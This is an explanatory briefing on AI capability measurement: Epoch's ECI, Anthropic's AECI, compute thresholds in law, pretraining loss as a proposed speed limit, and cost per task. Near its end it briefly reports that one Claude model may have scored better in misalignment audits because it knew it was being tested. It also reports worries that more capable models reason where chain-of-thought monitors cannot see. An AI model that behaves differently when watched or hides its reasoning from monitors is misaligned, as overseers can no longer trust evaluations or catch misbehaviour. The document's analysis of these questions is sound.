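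Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with the machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. A briefer who saw only the ARC-AGI scores would think progress had been more than twice as fast.

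Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them from the same scores it uses to estimate capabilities. Models that have taken more than one test let Epoch place the tests on a common scale. Suppose the slope α is 1 for every test, and model P scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one. P's capability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. Model Q has taken only the new test and scores 50%. Q is therefore 1 unit more capable than P, and we can predict that it would score about 95% on the old test.

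Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all 1,324 scores at once. They left out models with three or fewer results because these would have too few links to the rest. They didn't give the computer release dates or training compute figures, so any trend over time had to come from the scores.

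### What Ho and colleagues found

Among models that were the best at their release, capability rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, and GPT-5, which scored 2.65. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

The researchers offered two kinds of evidence that the scale measures something real. Its rankings broadly matched users' experience of the models. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons that METR had measured separately, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This evidence supports the scale's ordering of models, though time horizons also come from tests, many of them in programming.

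Estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least reliable. When almost every model scores near zero on a test, the scores show little about how much harder it is than others, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstated the difficulty of such tests. They also used the framework to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency and to look for accelerations in simulated and real trends.

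Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls the public index an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. The index now uses 41 benchmarks.

### Reading an ECI score

Epoch stretched and shifted the scale for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, the same models scored 1.81 and 2.65. Dividing one score by the other would make GPT-5 seem 46% better on the paper's scale and 15% better on the public one. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both scales have an arbitrary zero, as Celsius does.

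Differences on the paper's scale can be converted to ECI points. One unit is about 24 points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI later put the pace at 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). A briefer can use that figure to judge roughly how large a gap in scores is.

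Epoch AI's table of results to December 2025 also shows how wide the uncertainty is. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. Each range covers seven or eight points, about half a year of progress at the recent pace, so Gemini's two-point lead was weak evidence that it was the better model. The table gives no range for GPT-5 because its score is fixed by definition. The ranges for other models describe their position relative to the two models with fixed scores, so the missing range doesn't mean that Epoch knows GPT-5's capability exactly.

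Epoch has since changed its statistical method to make these ranges more rigorous (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% range.

Existing ECI scores can also change, because Epoch estimates all scores jointly and a new result for one model slightly shifts the others. Epoch's published tables have listed o3 at both 146.8 and 147.1. A briefing that quotes an ECI score should include its retrieval date.

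### Other indexes a briefer will meet

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the online method summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores because most of the benchmarks are internal and few results link them to Epoch's data. The names are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, had to be corrected the day after publication to distinguish the internal version from the public leaderboard.

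AECI matters to policymakers because Anthropic uses it when assessing whether AI is speeding up AI research. The usual calculation fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR warned that the estimate could be inflated if models were overfitted to the benchmarks or if Anthropic's progress in the earlier period was unusually slow. AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

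METR has its own index, the MCI, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. That purpose is narrower than the ECI's, which alone could make a model rank differently on the two indexes.

Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts in its Intelligence Index, whereas Epoch infers this from the pattern of results. Chosen weights are easier to explain to a board, but the choice can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, while model B scores 65% and 80%. B leads by 72.5 to 70 with equal weights, but A leads by 72 to 71 if coding counts for 60% of the total. The right weighting depends on what the reader needs a model for.

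Scores from different indexes cannot be compared, because each index has its own tests and scale. Leading models score in the 60s on the Artificial Analysis index, so readers are unlikely to mistake those scores for ECI scores, but ECI and AECI scores can look alike. If one company reports a ten-point gain on AECI and a rival reports an eight-point gain on the ECI, the figures don't show which improved more. Dividing one slope by another, as METR did, removes the units, but the tests still differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found no clear explanation for why the two indexes diverge. His best guess is that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in difficult mathematics affects the ECI more.

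### Whether an index deserves to be the headline

The argument for opening a briefing with an index depends on three assumptions: that benchmark scores rise and fall together, that a single dimension captures most of the differences between models, and that equal steps along that dimension represent equal progress. The evidence is strongest for the first assumption and weakest for the third.

#### Scores that move together

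Epoch found that benchmark scores are strongly correlated, and the ECI equation predicts them fairly well. Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Lewis compares this with human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single IQ score summarises the pattern. He adds that the pattern depends on who takes the tests. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, but a single score would work less well if models took IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. A high ECI therefore supports a comparison with other models but can't be read as a human level, and neither of the scale's two fixed points is a person.

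#### One dimension or several

Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it cannot fully represent what a model can do. In their results, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things.

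The approximation fails when the tests cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied a version of IRT that allows several dimensions to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The method used no information about each benchmark's purpose, but it separated general reasoning from safety, which includes whether a model refuses harmful requests. A second dimension is not surprising, since ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, but it shows that reasoning scores are a poor substitute for safety scores. Safety itself may need more than one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

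A single score is a reasonable summary of a model's performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, but a higher score does not show whether the model is safer.

#### The size of a step

Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear. According to its *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch also calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When the ECI launched, for example, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. On Epoch's account, then, a briefer can compare models and describe a steeper slope as faster progress.

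Lewis disputes the second part, arguing that the size of the steps comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention, and that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. Suppose a model raises the score on a test from 50% to 90%, and its successor reaches 99%. Under the logistic curve with α = 1, the steps are 2.2 and 2.4 units, so the second advance is slightly larger. Under another S-shaped curve that statisticians use, derived from the bell curve, the same scores give steps of 1.28 and 1.04 units, so the second advance is almost a fifth smaller than the first.

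In practice this matters less than the example suggests. The two curves have nearly the same shape in the middle, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Lewis himself considers the problem minor for the broad picture, though it can change the relative size of small gaps between neighbouring models.

Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks. Designers want benchmarks that can separate today's leading models, so they write tasks of the kind those models are starting to master. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers have also trained reasoning models to do. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks in the ECI separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the benchmarks released before 2024.

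If a model improved by 3 units in coding and 1 unit in everything else, an index that gave coding half the weight would rise by 2 units. If designers then added enough coding tests to raise coding's weight to 80%, the same model would gain 2.6 units. The ECI has the same weakness, even though it is not a simple average, because the mix of tests affects which improvements count. Lewis suggests that this could explain some of the disputed 2024 acceleration, but calls his evidence far from conclusive.

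IRT can distinguish improvements in models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, once shifted and stretched. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the method yields only a ranking. Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for different school years into one scale. Children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the linking method. These researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most of the possible scores missing.

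Despite these objections, a sustained rise over several years and across many tests is strong evidence that models have improved, and Epoch's scores are a better basis for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one than any single benchmark. A small change in slope is much weaker evidence that the pace of progress has changed. Before telling a minister that progress has sped up, a briefer should check that the change also appears when the set of tests stays fixed.

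Combining tests doesn't remove developers' incentive to make their models look good either. Epoch AI takes some results from developers, who may publish only flattering ones, and tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It can do less about developers who train their models for the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones, a gap that often comes up in debates about export controls.

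### What an index hides

A general score can hide an unusual strength or weakness in the field the reader cares about, so Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, using only the benchmarks in each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tests.

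Claude models have consistently scored higher in software than their general ECI would predict, and lower in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap had narrowed to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A bank that needs a model to maintain its software could therefore pick the wrong one by choosing the top model in the general ranking. In the extreme case, a highly specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI.

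Cybersecurity is a more serious gap because the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a sudden improvement in hacking ability could barely affect it. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI had to build a separate index to examine the claim. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Epoch concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. An official who followed only the general index would have had to infer this from scores in other fields.

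The Cyber ECI now adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general set. It can reveal a one-off jump like this, but Epoch warns against using its field-specific indexes to compare long-term progress, because Epoch rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The lines for mathematics and software can therefore rise together on a chart even if the two abilities improved at quite different speeds.

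## Compute and training loss

Training compute and pretraining loss are available sooner than benchmark scores and indices, which can't be calculated until there is a model to test. A company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and it can measure loss while the model still only predicts text. Both metrics appeal to people who want rules to apply before a dangerous model exists. Legislators have already written compute into law, and since November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly debated whether to use loss to limit the pace of AI development.

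### Counting operations

For pretraining, the usual estimate of training compute, in FLOP, is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (mostly the network's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 follows from how training works. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each weight by an input and add the result to a total, which is two operations per weight for every token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

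For example, Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders who don't know these numbers can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. This method requires guessing how busy the chips were, so the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

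Using the wrong *N* causes a larger error. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should count only those. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token requires one-twentieth of the compute that its total parameter count suggests.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have to decide which developers a rule covers before anyone can test their models. Compute is useful for this because developers know in advance how many chips and tokens they plan to use, so they can tell a regulator that a run will exceed a compute threshold. The figure is also hard to dispute because it comes from engineering records rather than a judgement about what the model can do. A run near the legal thresholds costs many millions of dollars, so a compute rule does not affect most universities and small companies.

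| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
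| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two levels, so a model trained with that much compute would meet the European presumption but not the American thresholds. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the European threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

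The formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives a minimum for the compute that counts under these laws. A recital to the EU AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. A developer near a legal threshold could still dispute which operations belong in the total.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, and some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan disclosed this on 4 December, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

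Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better methods. He expects a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of his post, adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

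The disclosure does not by itself exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company is a frontier developer under that law once it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the compute threshold, and Kaplan's statement covered only most of the year's models. But the law's duties for each new frontier model may not apply to a model below the threshold, even if it is among the best in the world.

Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason for the drift. It measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same level of ability as methods and data improve. Ho and colleagues, whose statistical framework underlies the ECI, estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months, or about 25 months if the true gain is only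 threefold a year. At either rate, the level of ability at which models reach a fixed legal threshold rises over time.

Other changes disrupt the relationship between compute and ability more abruptly. An operation used for reinforcement learning does not have the same effect as one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in ability. Inference compute adds ability after training has ended, so the legal count of training compute does not include it.

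Training compute is a poor guide to the capability of a small model made by distillation, in which developers train it on the outputs of a larger model. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of its output. The second training run takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about 400 times fewer, yet the small model may have much of the larger model's skill on the tasks those outputs cover.

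Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. For a briefing on which companies or countries can compete, the total stock of chips is more informative than the size of one training run. A thousandfold difference in training compute between two models of the same year is also informative. Training compute is unreliable for comparing models that are within a factor of ten of each other, or that developers trained years apart.

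### Effective compute

Researchers sometimes use a measure called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since a chosen base year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold each year and methods became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year and nearly 14,000-fold over three years.

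The 24 has a definite meaning. A developer stuck with the base year's methods would need 24 times as many operations to match a model trained a year later. It does not mean that AI becomes 24 times as capable. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs, show why. A common form is

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, *A* is a constant, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α is small. With an illustrative value of 0.05, multiplying *C* by 24 reduces the part of the loss above *E* by 15%. The 14,000-fold increase reduces it by 38%. These percentages describe skill at predicting text, which differs from what a minister means by ability.

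Effective compute also isn't independent evidence that scores will keep rising. Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by observing how much less compute it takes to reach a given score, so effective compute is largely the trend in scores restated in units of compute.

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If hardware growth is between threefold and fivefold a year, and efficiency growth is between threefold and ninefold, their product is between 9-fold and 45-fold a year. Over three years, that becomes 729-fold to about 91,000-fold. Some advisers also multiply by the growth in spending, which double-counts hardware growth because the spending buys the chips.

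### What loss measures

Pretraining loss is a closer measure of ability than compute, because it measures the result of training. Testers give the base model text it did not see in training and check the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here about 2.9, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens.

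A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because the compressed file needs to store only what the model failed to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) builds on this equivalence to argue that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a good compressor on a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques harness that intelligence.

The loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on one document is 900. A tokenizer that cuts the document into 1,000 tokens gives a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that cuts it into 1,500 gives 0.6, although the model predicted the document equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison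 would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same test text.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

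A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. (These are geometric averages, and they assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms.) The difference between a 2022 chatbot and a system that does original mathematics is only ten percentage points on this measure, so a non-expert can't judge the consequences of a change in loss from its size.

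Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. During the flat period, many commentators concluded that pretraining had plateaued. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new data as evidence against that view, and the data are convincing on this narrow point.

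It is less certain how precisely the published figures show the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that they don't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

### Seven times faster than what

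METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss curve, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits give a speedup of four to ten times.

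Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate and about 17 months at the old one.

An acceleration is also surprising because, if compute grows by a constant factor each year, the scaling law above predicts that loss will fall by slightly less each year.

But a ratio can be large because its denominator is small, and OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.01 in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. Over the whole period since 2022, it fell by roughly 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only about three times that. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, suggests the unexciting explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a backlog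 of unused computing power. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, without claiming certainty.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply, give some support to the catch-up explanation. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, at roughly 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November. These rates are rough because they come from only a few points, but the speedup is far less than sevenfold. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had never levelled off.

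The two companies' loss figures cannot go on one chart because the companies used different test data. Claude 1's loss is less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra is more than three years newer and far more capable. A briefer can say that OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since early 2026 than in the years before, but not that AI is now progressing seven times faster. The sevenfold figure covers one company and one stage of training, and its starting period was unusually slow.

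### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposes common limits, each with a concrete condition for going beyond it, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also proposes shared standards for evaluating models and for testing the written arguments that they are safe.

One argument for using training loss is that it avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss has no visible ceiling yet, and it covers skills that nobody has thought to test. Researchers have also predicted the loss of a training run from experiments that used 300 times less compute. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how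 strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives a company some warning before reinforcement learning begins.

Loss must have a floor, but nobody knows where it is, so it is hard to judge how much a given fall matters. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. It is also easier to forecast a model's loss than its capabilities. Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale.

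#### Kaplan's paired figures

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. He compared the losses OpenAI had published with the same models' AECI scores. 机器之心 reports the figures as follows.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

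Anthropic produces the AECI index and has a commercial interest in how its rival's proposal fares. This hardly affects the argument, because nobody disputes that o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, ECI scores rise 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier were gaining 14 points a year, models held at a constant loss would still gain about seven. A cap on loss could therefore at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

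#### Making a model look worse

Developers usually game benchmarks to raise their scores, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look less capable. Kaplan argues that this would have almost no downside for them, because customers don't choose models for their low loss. A developer could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Any of these would raise the loss, but the finished product could be just as good after reinforcement learning. By contrast, a company could lower its score on an index such as the ECI only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

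*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an extreme example of gaming, a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −ln(*p*) grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but catching subtler versions would require auditors who can read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. It may sometimes be unclear whether a change is gaming at all, for instance if a company has a good technical reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

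#### What a limit would do

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They analysed a simple version, in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least a few months, and judged it good but worse than other ways of slowing down. Their main worry is what they call overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or if someone leaked or stole the methods, progress could jump most of the way back to its old path. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

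They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. That system could then build more capable ones despite the cap. They are less worried than Davidmanheim about comparing companies, because they expect a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

Kaplan fears that a limit would also make models less safe, by pushing companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. As evidence, he reports four recent Claude models' scores in automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores improved as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, as he says, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most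 aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

Evidence also supports OpenAI's opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitors can improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is larger. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside overall ability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

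### Why loss broke trend and the indexes did not

If better base models make better finished models, the sudden improvement of 2026 ought to appear in the capability indexes. According to METR, neither the ECI nor its own MCI shows a break at that time. (Anthropic's AECI has sped up since October 2025, but it contains a different mix of tests.)

Two years earlier, the mismatch was in the opposite direction, with abilities improving faster while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of ability. Progress on three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

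In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more output, for example by reasoning at greater length. Larger gains from extra output can raise benchmark scores while loss does not change. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens freely, so they reflect both kinds of progress. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. A steady index could therefore mask a change from a period when models mainly got better at using long reasoning to one when the base models improved.

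This METR note offers a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, loosely fits the hypothesis. It showed no acceleration in 2024, and the test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, and it suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. Testing old and new models with the same small limit on output tokens would be a more direct check. If METR is right, those scores should have stayed nearly flat through 2024 and 2025 and climbed quickly in 2026, as the base models did.

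## Cost per task

Extra inference compute often raises a model's score, but it also costs money. People use "cost per task" to mean several different quantities, which are easiest to tell apart on a curve of score against spending.

### One curve, several measures

Suppose a company can pay either an AI agent or a programmer to make its software run faster. These invented figures show how much faster each would make it.

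| Spending | Agent | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| $2,400 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| $10,000 | 3.0% | 10.0% |

The agent gains one percentage point each time the budget grows tenfold, while the programmer gains one point for every $1,000. The general pattern, which METR considers accurate for most tasks today, is that agents do well on small budgets and then level off, and people overtake them on large ones.

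Most benchmarks report the score at fixed spending, such as the 2% improvement the agent achieves with $1,000. Studies of falling prices instead fix the score and measure the spending required to reach it. A 2% improvement costs $1,000 with the agent and $2,000 with the programmer, so the agent is half as expensive. That ratio depends on the target. The agent costs a tenth as much as the programmer for a 1% improvement, but more than three times as much for a 3% improvement.

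The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a human begins to do better than the agent, here about $2,400. It is not the amount the company should spend on the agent, because after about $430 each further dollar buys more improvement from the programmer. At $430, the agent has achieved an improvement of about 1.6%, which would have cost roughly $1,640 in programmer's time, so the company has saved about $1,200.

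Charts of these curves usually show spending on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The agent's curve then becomes a straight line, which looks like steady progress even though each extra point requires ten times the budget. Toby Ord pointed this out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, which discusses the chart OpenAI used to introduce its o1 model.

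### The price of a correct answer

Many tasks have only right and wrong answers. For these, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average, so at $2 an attempt its cost-of-pass is $5. A model that costs $6 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $6.67. These figures leave out the cost of checking which answers are right. If a person spends $10 of working time checking each attempt, the cost rises to $12 / 0.4 = $30 for the first model and $16 / 0.9 = $17.78 for the second, making the second model cheaper.

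The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 40% score could instead mean that the model always solves 40 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 60. Retrying those 60 would waste money, and their cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost for each problem separately and use the price of a human expert wherever that is lower. They assume the expert is almost always right, which somewhat understates the cost of human work.

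The best-value model in the tests depended on the task. All the models could add two-digit numbers accurately, so there was no reason to use OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama 3.1 8B. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, an expert had to step in more often for Llama, so the average cost was $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1.

A model's cost-of-pass also changes with the budget for each attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular examined this on difficult hacking tasks, dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the cost per success first fell as budgets grew and then rose. Small budgets cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while some of the money in very large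 budgets was spent continuing attempts that had already gone wrong.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

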